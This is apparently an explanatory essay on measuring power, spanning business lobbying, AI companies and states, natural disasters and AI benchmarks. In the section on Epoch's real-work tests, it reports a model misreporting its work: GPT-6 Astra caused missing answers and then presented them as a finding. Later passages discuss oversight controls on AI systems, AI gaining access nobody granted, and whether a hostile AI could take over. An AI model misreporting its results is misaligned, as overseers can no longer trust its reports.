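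The size of this effect depends on which companies could leave and how much the country needs them. A software company can move its profits more easily than a mining company can move a copper deposit. Culpepper describes research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland and Hungary, which both built their economies around foreign investment. Irish governments of different parties all accommodated American technology companies, but the companies also came to depend on Ireland's low taxes and on its government to defend their interests in the European Union. Hungary's government made generous deals with German carmakers such as BMW, but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, including Bayerische Landesbank, which was also a big German company.

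Lindblom's idea is hard to test because fear of losing investment can keep anyone from proposing a tax, which leaves no vote to observe. And if someone attributes every missing proposal to that fear, no evidence could count against the theory. Comparisons like the one between Hungary's carmakers and banks help because they show governments taking more care with the companies they need most.

### Whose preferences predict policy

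In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support at the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"), and scored how far interest groups favoured it. They also checked whether the government made the change within four years.

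The table shows how strongly each group's preferences predicted the outcome, first when Gilens and Page tested that group alone and then when they tested all three together.

| Group | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy quite well by themselves, but hardly at all once the preferences of economic elites and interest groups are taken into account. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. Many journalists reported that the study had found the United States to be an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page did not call it one.

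Critics have concentrated on how similar the two income groups' preferences are. If the groups agree on most policies, only the few disagreements can show whose preferences the government follows, and a few chance outcomes among those could make it seem that the government ignores one group.

Bashir (2015) tested this with simulated data. He gave average citizens a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, and applied a method similar to the original one. In over 20% of trials, the method estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero. But he also calculated that a true value near zero would be about two and a half times as likely as 0.4 to produce the published result. The evidence therefore favours Gilens and Page's reading, but much more weakly than their figures suggest.

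Bashir also found that average citizens and elites were on opposite sides of only 185 proposals, about a tenth of the total, and that average citizens got their way on 47% of those. Hersh reports that other reanalyses of the data, including *When do the Rich Win?* by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, likewise found wide agreement between the classes and only a narrow advantage for the rich.

Average citizens won 47% of disagreements, but that doesn't show they have nearly as much influence as elites. The government adopted only a third of proposed changes, so whoever opposed a change usually won. When the two groups disagreed, average citizens were more often the ones opposing change. If officials had ignored both groups and adopted a third of the proposals at random, average citizens would have won more than half of the disagreements. They won slightly less than half, which may mean that elites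 had somewhat more influence, but with 185 cases the difference could be due to chance.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* is also only indirect evidence about companies. Someone at the 90th income percentile might be a dentist or a senior engineer with no business to protect. The results for interest groups are more relevant. Business groups had a much larger combined effect than mass-membership groups, such as trade unions, but Bashir notes that this was because the data included more business groups. Individual groups of the two kinds had roughly equal influence.

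### What happens when the public pays attention

Hostile takeovers, in which someone buys a company against its managers' wishes, can put thousands of people out of work, but few voters keep track of takeover rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2010) compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands made these rules. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the process, which left managers' organizations with a great deal of influence. Culpepper sums up the finding in the seventh chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

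The same company can therefore have much more influence over one rule than over another, even with the same money, staff and expertise. Expertise, in particular, is very useful in a committee room where everyone accepts that the subject is technical, but much less useful in a referendum campaign against opponents with a simple message.

Swiss referendums show both the pattern and its limits. In 2013 voters approved restrictions on executive pay that business associations had opposed. Two years later the associations campaigned against a national inheritance tax, presented it as a danger to small family firms, and won. Culpepper thinks businesses can still win public arguments when united, but are increasingly divided. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, most large companies wanted Britain to stay, while smaller ones were split.

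Public attention probably reduces companies' influence, but comparing quiet issues with prominent ones may exaggerate the effect. The public may pay attention to an issue because it already dislikes what companies are doing, as with executive pay. In that case, companies would have had trouble even if newspapers had ignored the issue.

### Why a company's wins can mislead

Suppose one company supports ten bills and eight of them pass, but seven would have passed without its help. Another company supports ten bills that would all have failed, and gets two of them through. The first company has the higher success rate, 80% against 20%, but it changed only one result while the second changed two. Ranking the companies by wins would put the less influential one first, just as it would put Dahl's chameleon senator at the top of a list of influential senators.

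Lobbyists' influence is often hard to measure because they spend most of their time helping officials who already agree with them. They supply research, count likely votes and suggest arguments that might persuade a particular member of Congress. If a bill passes, both the lobbyist and the politician can claim the credit, and it is hard for anyone else to tell what would have happened without the lobbyist.

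Losses can mislead too, because they leave out what a company already has. For decades, American banks earned interest on student loans that the federal government would repay if the students did not. A bank that lost every attempt to improve these terms would still have had an excellent arrangement. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects the advantages of wealthy groups, so a study of attempts to change it will miss much of their power. Congress ended the student loan arrangement in 2010, which shows that even a long-standing privilege can depend on the government's continued consent.

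### AI companies and the state

A company and a state can also strengthen each other. Singh and Reuel distinguish four cases: a company can strengthen or weaken a state, and a state can strengthen or weaken a company. They illustrate each with a case study:

- **A company strengthens a state.** The Chinese developer DeepSeek censors its models' answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and its technology has become part of government services and surveillance systems.
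- **A company weakens a state.** Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, and Facebook and Instagram also gave Russians access to news that their own government wanted to suppress.
- **A state strengthens a company.** The Trump administration removed rules on AI and supported Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.
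- **A state weakens a company.** The European Union can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their annual turnover, and its AI Act imposes further duties on companies that develop AI.

A power level can't easily describe the relationship between DeepSeek and the Chinese government, because both gained, but in different ways. DeepSeek got customers and official support, while the government got better surveillance and a symbol of national success. On a single scale, any relative gain for the company would be a relative loss for the government.

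The Facebook case is different because Meta, its owner, was not trying to weaken the United States. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a company undermines a state deliberately or provides a tool that others misuse. The damage to an election may be similar either way, but only a deliberate effort would be evidence that the company can get the results it wants.

The European Union has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Many companies wanted a delay and got one, but this doesn't show how much they influenced the decision, because officials had their own reasons, including the late arrival of the technical standards that companies would have to meet.

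Singh and Reuel suggest that later studies could compare AI companies' revenue with states' GDP, though they do not measure power themselves. They also note that some companies' valuations exceed the GDP of many small countries, a common comparison in the press. A valuation is the price of owning the whole company, while GDP covers a single year's production, so this is like comparing the price of one person's house with another's salary. Revenue is at least an annual figure, but a company must spend most of it on staff, equipment and suppliers, and neither revenue nor valuation measures the power to make laws.

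In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was both influential and vulnerable to criticism. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the bill would have let the government block an AI model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

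Few people can put a draft law in front of members of Congress, and Anthropic could do so partly because it knows more about its own technology than legislators do. The draft shows that the company had access, but showing influence would require evidence that Congress passed something it would otherwise have rejected. The episode also fits Culpepper's finding, since Anthropic promised the revision after publication had turned a private effort into a public argument.

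In the same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Axios, October 2026). A subpoena legally obliges a company to respond, but does not establish that it did anything wrong. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

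Anthropic was trying to influence the American government's future powers while one part of that government, the FTC, was using powers it already had. Asking whether Anthropic or "the government" is more powerful treats Congress, the FTC and the courts as one actor, although a company can have allies in one of them and be in serious trouble with another.

### Comparing a company with a state

Comparisons between a company and a government make sense when they concern a particular result. The table gives four examples.

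| Result | What the company can do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a product out of the country | Refuse to sell it there | Ban it |
| Keep a product available in the country | Offer it, if the law allows | Permit it, and pay or persuade someone to supply it |
| Recruit a leading AI engineer | Offer a very high salary | Offer public service, usually for less money |
| Make the whole population pay for a project | Ask customers to pay | Tax everyone |

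Either a company or a government can keep the company's product out of a country, but keeping it available usually takes both. A government is therefore much better at stopping a company than at making it do something useful, which is why officials who could easily close a company may still negotiate with it. Money gives the company an advantage in recruitment. Revenue or profit is a sensible basis for comparing the two there, because they want the same engineers, but a poor basis for comparing their ability to tax people.

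A company's influence also depends on the country. The same company may provide a fifth of a small country's tax revenue and less than a thousandth of a large one's, so it may quickly get a meeting with the small country's prime minister but have little access to senior officials in the large one.

The British East India Company had its own army, but it still depended on a charter that Parliament could change. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India, collected taxes there and had defeated several Indian states in war. Parliament took away most of its trading monopoly in 1813, transferred its Indian territories and armed forces to the Crown in 1858, and dissolved it in 1874.

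## Earthquakes, storms and viruses: harm without aims

Earthquakes, storms and viruses have no aims, yet some have killed more people than most wars. We can study their capacity to harm without asking whether the damage served a purpose. Earthquakes are also a good test of how well one number predicts damage, because seismologists can measure an earthquake's energy far more precisely than anyone can measure a state's power.

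### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti near its capital, Port-au-Prince. Less than seven weeks later, one of magnitude 8.8 struck central Chile. According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy (more exactly, 10^1.5). The Chilean earthquake was 1.8 steps larger, so it released about 500 times as much energy (10^(1.5 × 1.8)).

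The 2010 Chilean earthquake killed far fewer people. USGS's *Report on the 2010 Chilean earthquake and tsunami response* (2011) gives 521 confirmed deaths, with another 56 people missing and presumed dead. The tsunami killed perhaps a third of the confirmed victims.

Nobody knows how many people died in the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. For most of the first year, the government's figure was about 230,000. On the first anniversary, the prime minister raised it to 316,000 without explanation (Columbia Journalism Review, *Two Years Later, Haitian Earthquake Death Toll in Dispute*, 2012). Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013), in *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, calculate that this increase would have required finding 327 more bodies every day since April 2010. They also found that the government had overestimated the number of badly damaged buildings by about 70%. Their own estimate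 of the death toll relies mainly on the government's earlier count for each district, reduced to fit the damage engineers later recorded.

Other researchers estimated the death toll by interviewing survivors. Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013), in *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, surveyed 1,197 affected households in Port-au-Prince a year after the earthquake. They found that it had killed about 24 in every 1,000 household members, and applied rates like this to the whole affected population. Their estimate may be too low because they could not interview households in which everyone died. The anthropologist Timothy Schwartz reached similar figures in a study for USAID, the American aid agency. A USAID official objected that Schwartz's sample was unrepresentative and left out badly damaged rural areas, according to KFF Health News' *Flaws Identified In U.S. Haiti Quake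 Death Toll Report*.

| Estimate | Deaths in Haiti |
|---|---|
| Haitian government, 2011 | 316,000 |
| Haitian government, 2010 | about 230,000 |
| Daniell and colleagues | 122,000–167,000 |
| Doocy and colleagues | 49,000–87,000 |
| Schwartz | 46,000–85,000 |

The dispute is partly political, since a high toll helps to attract aid and a low one can help to justify cutting it. But even Schwartz's lowest figure is 80 times Chile's toll, counting Chile's missing as dead, so the Haitian earthquake killed at least 40,000 times as many people per unit of energy released.

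Some of this gap comes from the earthquakes themselves. An earthquake has one magnitude, but the strength of the shaking varies from place to place, depending on the distance from the fault, the depth of the earthquake and the ground underfoot. Soft mud shakes more than bedrock. USGS compares two earthquakes of almost equal magnitude, at Northridge, California, and Nisqually, Washington. The Northridge earthquake was slightly smaller but much closer to the surface, and it shook a wider area more intensely.

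Haiti's earthquake was about 13 kilometres deep and 25 kilometres from the capital, while Chile's was about 25 kilometres deep and farther from large towns, according to Earth Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's*. In Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, the geophysicist Emile Okal gives another reason why Chile's earthquake did less damage. Giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, but vibrations of about one cycle per second are the most effective at knocking down walls. A giant earthquake therefore affects a larger area without necessarily shaking any one building harder.

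### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The rest of the explanation lies with the people and buildings that the earthquakes hit. In *Disaster risk* (2017), the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines the risk of a disaster as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, where "capacity" means a society's means of coping. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* gives a simpler version:

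risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance that shaking, wind or flooding of a given strength will reach a place. Exposure is the number of people or the amount of property there, and vulnerability is how easily the event would harm them.

Suppose a city of one million people has a 1% chance of strong shaking in any year, and that such shaking would kill 2% of its people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.02, or 200 deaths a year. If better buildings reduced the proportion killed to 0.01%, the same earthquakes would cause an expected one death a year.

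More people felt Chile's earthquake than Haiti's, so exposure can't explain Haiti's higher death toll. About 12 million Chileans lived in areas of strong shaking, compared with about 3.1 million people in the affected parts of Haiti. Chile's earthquake killed about one in 20,000 of those Chileans, while Haiti's killed at least one in 70 people in the affected areas, based on Schwartz's lowest estimate. Shaking was stronger and buildings were weaker near Port-au-Prince, and both contributed to this difference, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

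The time of day doesn't explain it either. Chile's earthquake came at 3:34 in the morning, when most people were at home in bed. Haiti's came shortly before five in the afternoon, when, as Daniell and colleagues note, many people were outdoors.

Building quality made a large difference. Haiti had few construction standards for earthquakes and enforced them poorly, so even luxury hotels and the United Nations headquarters collapsed. Chile enforces a strict building code and makes owners liable for ten years for losses caused by violations. Its earthquake still destroyed more than 350,000 homes, but only five buildings designed by engineers.

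Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, compare Haiti's earthquake with one of the same magnitude that killed nobody in New Zealand in September 2010. They found that 83% of all deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous three decades occurred in countries more corrupt than their incomes would predict. Corruption is especially dangerous in construction because each stage of the work hides the one before. Once the concrete has set, for example, nobody can see that a builder left out half the steel. They acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate corruption from poverty, and that the figures have no predictive value.

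New Zealand also shows that good building rules are not enough to prevent deaths. In February 2011, an earthquake with less than a tenth of the energy of the previous one struck almost directly under Christchurch and killed 185 people. The building code was the same, but this time the strongest shaking was in a city.

Storms show the same pattern. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr hit the country in 2007 with stronger winds and killed about 3,400, according to the official count. By then Bangladesh had built shelters and a warning system, and it evacuated many people before the storm arrived.

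The formula is a simplification, because its three parts affect one another. For example, how much building quality matters depends on the hazard, since well-built and badly built houses may both survive weak shaking and both collapse in the most violent shaking. Calling people vulnerable does not mean they are to blame, since most residents of Port-au-Prince had little say over how builders made their homes. Still, the formula explains why a score for the earthquake alone cannot predict its death toll. The prediction also needs facts about the place, just as Carroll and Kenkel's forecasts of disputes between states needed facts about both sides.

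### Two viruses

A virus releases hardly any energy, has no brain and makes no plans. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is about 30,000 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome contains about 7.5 kilobytes of information, as much as a few pages of text.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) that 13.3 to 16.6 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021. It also puts deaths in 2020 at 6.2% above the expected number, or roughly 3.5 million excess deaths. The newer figures therefore imply about 14 million for the first two years, which is within the earlier range. Governments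 reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the four years.

Excess deaths include people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full. Fewer road deaths during a lockdown would lower the total, offsetting some of the deaths the virus caused. As with the attacks of September 11, the total depends partly on how people responded. The virus's small genome also understates what it needed to spread, because it relied on the machinery of human cells to copy itself and on human travel to cross oceans.

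Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them with a relative of the cowpox virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to find, and one vaccine gave long-lasting protection against every strain. A human enemy would have noticed the campaign and tried to defeat it, perhaps by hiding the sick or attacking the vaccinators. Smallpox could not do this, so it disappeared within about a decade of a determined effort against it, even though it had killed hundreds of millions of people.

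Some natural threats change under pressure, though nothing plans the change. WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, relied heavily on the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes that survived spraying passed on their resistance, which was one reason WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Evolution can therefore produce something like a counter-strategy, but only from variations that happen to arise, and it cannot prepare for a campaign that hasn't started.

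### Measuring how well an agent steers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly an agent steers events towards what it wants. The method requires a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them from best to worst. One then counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one that occurred:

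optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Suppose someone arranges ten coins on a table and wants as many heads as possible. There are 1,024 possible patterns. Only one has ten heads, so achieving it scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Eleven patterns have at least nine heads, so nine heads score log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. If every coin shows tails, all 1,024 patterns are at least as good and the score is zero.

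A storm has no power-level score, because it has no preferences by which to rank outcomes. Inferring its preferences from the damage it did doesn't solve this, because the same method could give anything a high score. A storm that destroys one particular set of houses has produced a very unlikely pattern of damage, so it would score very high if we assumed it preferred exactly that pattern. Thirty coin tosses would also score high, because they always produce a sequence with a chance of about one in a billion, and we could assume afterwards that the coins preferred that sequence.

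*Measuring Optimization Power* guards against this by letting us assume a mind with certain goals only if doing so improves our predictions enough to justify the added complexity. A forecaster who knows the air pressure and sea temperature gains nothing by assuming that the storm has goals. Viruses are less clear-cut, because Yudkowsky's measure also covers processes such as natural selection. If we rank outcomes by how many copies of a virus exist, we can predict that variants which spread faster will become more common. By that ranking, smallpox did very well for centuries, but by 1980 almost no copies were left.

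The score also depends on how one counts the outcomes. Someone who cares only about the number of heads might list eleven outcomes, from no heads to ten. Ten heads is then one outcome in eleven and scores about 3.5 bits instead of 10, although the coins and the preferences are the same. Weighting each outcome by its probability without the agent's interference gives the same score on both lists. If the coins would otherwise have landed at random, ten heads had a chance of one in 1,024 on either list. The weighted measure resembles Dahl's, since both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For wars and elections, unlike coins, working out what would have happened otherwise is usually the hardest part.

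Even a correct score doesn't measure how important the result is. The prisoner with ten light switches gets 10 bits for setting them in a favourite pattern, while a diplomat who prevents a war that had an even chance of breaking out gets one bit. A single score can also reflect luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins at odds of a million to one gets about 20 bits, so only repeated successes show that an agent is good at steering.

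However, the measure does separate steering from harm. In 1666 a fire that started in Thomas Farriner's bakery destroyed about 13,000 houses in London, including his own. Farriner would have preferred almost any other outcome, so his score is close to zero. An arsonist who wanted to burn down the city would have scored highly for the same fire.

### Whether a storm can be powerful

Someone who uses power levels could fairly object that earthquakes and viruses are not actors, so calling them powerful is only a figure of speech. Dahl noted that people commonly also use "power" for relations with inanimate objects, but he confined his definition to people. On that view, the death toll in Haiti does not refute a ranking of states.

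The objection is right about the word "power", but someone who wants to know what could kill a million people needs a list that includes hostile governments, viruses, and perhaps AI accidents that no AI system planned. Controlling outcomes requires agency, because someone has to choose the outcome, but something without agency, such as a storm, can still cause harm.

Aims can also make a given amount of force more harmful. An earthquake's location doesn't depend on how many people live there or how weak their houses are, but an attacker who picks the target chooses the exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. The nineteen hijackers of September 11 used far less energy than the Chilean earthquake released but killed about five times as many people.

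## From AI test scores to power in the world

An AI system's ability has no unit, unlike an earthquake's energy, but companies and researchers constantly test these systems. People often take a high score as a sign that a model could do a lot of useful work, and that ability as a sign that it could gain a lot of power.

A medical student may get top marks in every exam and still be bad at treating patients, and an excellent doctor can't prescribe drugs in a country that has not licensed her. Similarly, an AI system may do well on tests but be unable to do real work, or be able to do real work but have little power over outcomes.

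### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix. Most benchmarks are useful only for a while, because at first nearly every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later the best ones all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

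Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the model's score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The number α sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. If a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

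The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark and model Y only a hard one, and both scored 73%. A third model, Z, scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. X did worse than Z on the easy benchmark, and Y did better than Z on the hard one, so Y ranks first, Z second and X third. If the benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 2 and α is 2 for both, the capabilities are 1.5 for X, 2 for Z and 2.5 for Y. This assumes that Y would also have done well on the easy benchmark.

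Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. They used one for simplicity and to see how well it would work. It worked quite well, with predictions explaining about 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability figures also closely tracked the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a person would need.

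Only differences on the scale matter, as with Elo ratings, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The index can therefore rank models, but it can't show that one is twice as capable as another.

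The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Nash averaging removes this problem with duplicates. Ho and colleagues also think their collection leans towards maths and reasoning and covers only part of the work that people pay for.

### Why the scores rise together

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, and a single scale would be of little use if they didn't. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding.

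Factor analysis goes further and estimates how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor could explain. The answers differ:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds no need for another factor.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, but finds up to three factors that are larger than chance would produce.
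- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, using benchmarks created since 2023.

Earlier studies differed in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study in which a single factor explained 65.6% of the variation and another that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

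In people, a general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in scores on mental tests. Comparing AI models with people on this measure is misleading, because the models come from very different stages of a fast-moving technology and so may look more one-dimensional than people. If you tested children aged four to sixteen on reading and running, the two scores would be strongly correlated, since older children do better at both. Within a single school year, though, the best readers might be no faster than anyone else. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, some of which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank the same way.

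So a single number is good at separating generations of models, and much less good at separating models released in the same month.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also gives two possible reasons why one factor explains so much. One is that a single deep ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

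Epoch AI finds a little evidence for separate abilities in a weak second factor, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this did not make its models exceptional at maths. This matters for forecasts of power because a model that improves at programming should also improve at negotiation if there is one underlying ability. If the abilities are separate, developers have to invest in improving each one.

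### Two models that tie on the index

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in autumn 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order switched when Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, with Fable 5.1 scoring 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164.

Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results as they would a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

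The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graph too cluttered to read easily.

The successors of these two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on the index in November. On Epoch's real work, however, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in the comparison met the employee standard on any task.

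This is a small test from one organization, and a law firm or a hospital might have found a different gap. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed basic chart-making, for example, because Fable 5.1 usually gets charts right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that work. This is partly why Epoch found that no model met the standard.

Another new test reverses the order of the two models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. By the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each variant four times and gets all sixteen answers right.

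| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | roughly tied | roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work, graded by hand | 65% | 82% |
| Easy questions, one try | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Easy questions, sixteen correct answers in a row | 92.4% | 73.7% |

The gap grows from about 4 points on one try to almost 19 when the models have to be right every time. A few points of Fable 5.2's shortfall come from refusals and cut-off answers, not from wrong answers. The best five models averaged 85.8% by the strictest measure, although each could answer at least one question in every family.

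GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are also less random than the word "reliability" suggests, because they are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. If it had an independent 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time, and it does much better than that. Four tries instead of one raise its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Running the model again, or running a thousand copies of it, would do little to fix these mistakes.

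Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. A single person answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had discarded those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The best models are therefore already more accurate on one try than a typical person.

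But people and models fail at different things. People did worst on maths and rule-following (76%) and best on questions about pictures (84%), while the models averaged 98% on maths and 83% on pictures. The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order can be compared, and it is reversed. ECI gives each benchmark a single difficulty, which works for comparing models but not for placing people on the same scale, because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. The evidence for one general factor in AI models is therefore not evidence that one power level can measure both AI and humanity.

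The index does better at tracking change over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete paid online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Newer models do better both on tests and at real work, although a model can score high on tests and still complete few projects.

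### Uneven progress within cybersecurity

Even a score for one field can combine abilities that develop at different speeds. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

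An attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it. A defender mainly needs to find the flaw and then repair it, which is a third skill. A model that improves mostly at exploitation is more dangerous to owners who haven't repaired known flaws, but it may not help attackers much with flaws that nobody has discovered. A single "cyber score" would rise in the same way whichever ability had improved.

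Access to Mythos Preview mattered as much as its capabilities. The model could help organizations in Anthropic's programme but was of no direct use to those outside it.

### Power that people grant

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from this difference that debates about dangerous AI should focus less on intelligence and more on power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. An AI system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

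A model that writes perfect payment instructions, for example, can't move any money until a bank gives it access to accounts. The bank can limit which accounts it can use and the size of each payment, and require a person to approve anything unusual. In Dahl's terms, the model's amount of power over a payment might be close to 1 with full access and zero without it, though its ability is the same in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many such controls, including monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect organizations to be slow to hand over tasks where mistakes are serious, because an unreliable system is bad for business.

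Ability isn't the same as power, but ability and permission are partly linked. Someone who can exploit software flaws can get access that nobody granted, and this is the ability in which Mythos Preview improved most. A persuasive system may also be able to talk people into granting access. Competing companies may give AI systems more freedom than any one company would choose alone. Whether people can limit the power of AI systems therefore depends partly on which abilities improve, and a total score doesn't show which ones did.

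One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also points to a gap between ability and power. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answers "almost". He notes that this definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Those are large parts of running an army, a company or a government.

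### Dean Ball and his critics

Some tasks might be too hard even for an AI system with no restrictions. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and a former adviser in the Trump White House, argued this in a 2026 essay titled *2023*. He thinks many people who worry about AI safety are vague about how a superintelligence would do the things they fear. "Intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence", he writes. In his view, a hostile AI would fail to take over the world even without safeguards, because it would have to complete too many steps that need capital or involve complex systems that are hard to predict.

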